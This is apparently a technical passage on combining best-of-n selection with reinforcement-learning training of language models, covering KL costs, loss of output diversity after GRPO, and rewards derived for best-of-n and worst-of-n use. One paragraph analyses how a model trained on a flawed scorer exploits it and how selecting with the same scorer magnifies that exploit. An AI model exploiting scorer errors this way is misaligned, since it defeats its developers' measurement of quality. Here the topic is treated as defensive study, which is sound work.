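| Correlation between training and selection rewards | Combined KL (nats) | KL added by best-of-16 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.9 | −2.1 |
| 0 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 19.7 | 9.7 |

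When training and selection use the same reward, best-of-16 adds 9.7 nats to the trained model's KL from the original model, compared with 1.84 nats when applied to the original model directly. Best-of-n alone would need about a billion draws from the original model to reach the same total KL. If the two rewards disagree, selection moves the system back toward the original model.

When best-of-n samples from a trained model, the cap on rare outputs applies relative to that model. Suppose training has made some exploit of the scorer a thousand times more common, so that it appears in 1% of outputs. If best-of-16 uses the same scorer and the exploit gets the top score, it returns the exploit about 15% of the time. With a second scorer that ranks the exploit near the median, the figure falls to about 5 in a million. Using a different scorer for selection can therefore protect against errors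 in the training reward, as long as the two scorers don't share those errors.

Training can also make a model worse for selection. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open programming model, with the share of tests a program passed as the reward. The success rate on contest problems, which were also used for training, rose from 21.1% to 25.7% with one attempt but fell from 54.1% to 51.6% with 128. The trained model's outputs had become less varied, as Yue and colleagues had also found in math.

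### Training a model for selection

If developers know that they will use best-of-n, they can train the model for it. Balashankar and colleagues maximize the win rate of the best of n outputs from the trained model against the best of n from the reference model, minus β times the trained model's KL from the reference. They prove that ordinary KL-regularized training solves this problem if each output's reward is replaced by the rate at which the win rate rises when that output becomes slightly more probable.

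We can work this out for a continuum of outputs. Let u be an output's quantile under the reference model and H(u) the share of the trained model's outputs at or below that quantile. The best of n trained outputs falls below u with probability H(u)ⁿ, and the best of n reference outputs has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The trained system therefore wins with probability

1 − n∫H(u)ⁿ·uⁿ⁻¹du.

Adding a little probability at u raises H at every quantile above u. Differentiating gives the transformed reward

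−n²∫H(v)ⁿ⁻¹·vⁿ⁻¹dv,

with the integral running from u to 1. For n = 1 this is u − 1, so training should maximize the quantile itself. For n = 4 and light training, H(v) is close to v and the reward is u⁷ times a constant, plus another constant. The seventh power of the quantile is 0 for the worst output, 0.008 for the median, 0.48 at the 90th percentile and 1 for the best.

Because of this steep rise near the top, the simpler reward exp(10F) does almost as well for best-of-4. In Balashankar and colleagues' experiments, exp(5F) did better for best-of-2 and exp(10F) did better for best-of-4, as they had predicted from their calculations. Both rewards beat the other training methods at every n they tested, up to 32.

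Bagirov and colleagues derive a reward of similar shape in a different way. For every subset of k answers from a group, they credit each answer in the subset with the subset's best score. Suppose four programs pass 0%, 20%, 60% and 100% of the tests, and k is 2. Dividing each program's total credit by six, the number of possible pairs, gives 0.30, 0.30, 0.37 and 0.50. The two worst programs tie because both get 0.20 when paired with each other and their partner's score when paired with either better program. This objective improved the average best-of-k score by up to 3.7 percentage points over the baselines.

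Both methods make the generator depend more on selection. Balashankar and colleagues apply the KL penalty only to the generator, so the complete system moves farther from the reference model than the penalty measures. Training on u⁷ also does little to suppress the worst answers, so users may see them if someone turns selection off. For defense against worst-of-4 attacks, the same calculation gives a reward of −(1 − u)⁷, which is steep among the worst outputs and nearly flat among the best. In experiments on harmlessness, a reward of this shape raised the worst-of-n win rate by up to 5% over the best competing method. A model that serves users through best-of-n and must also withstand attackers who sample it directly needs training that improves both its best and its worst outputs.
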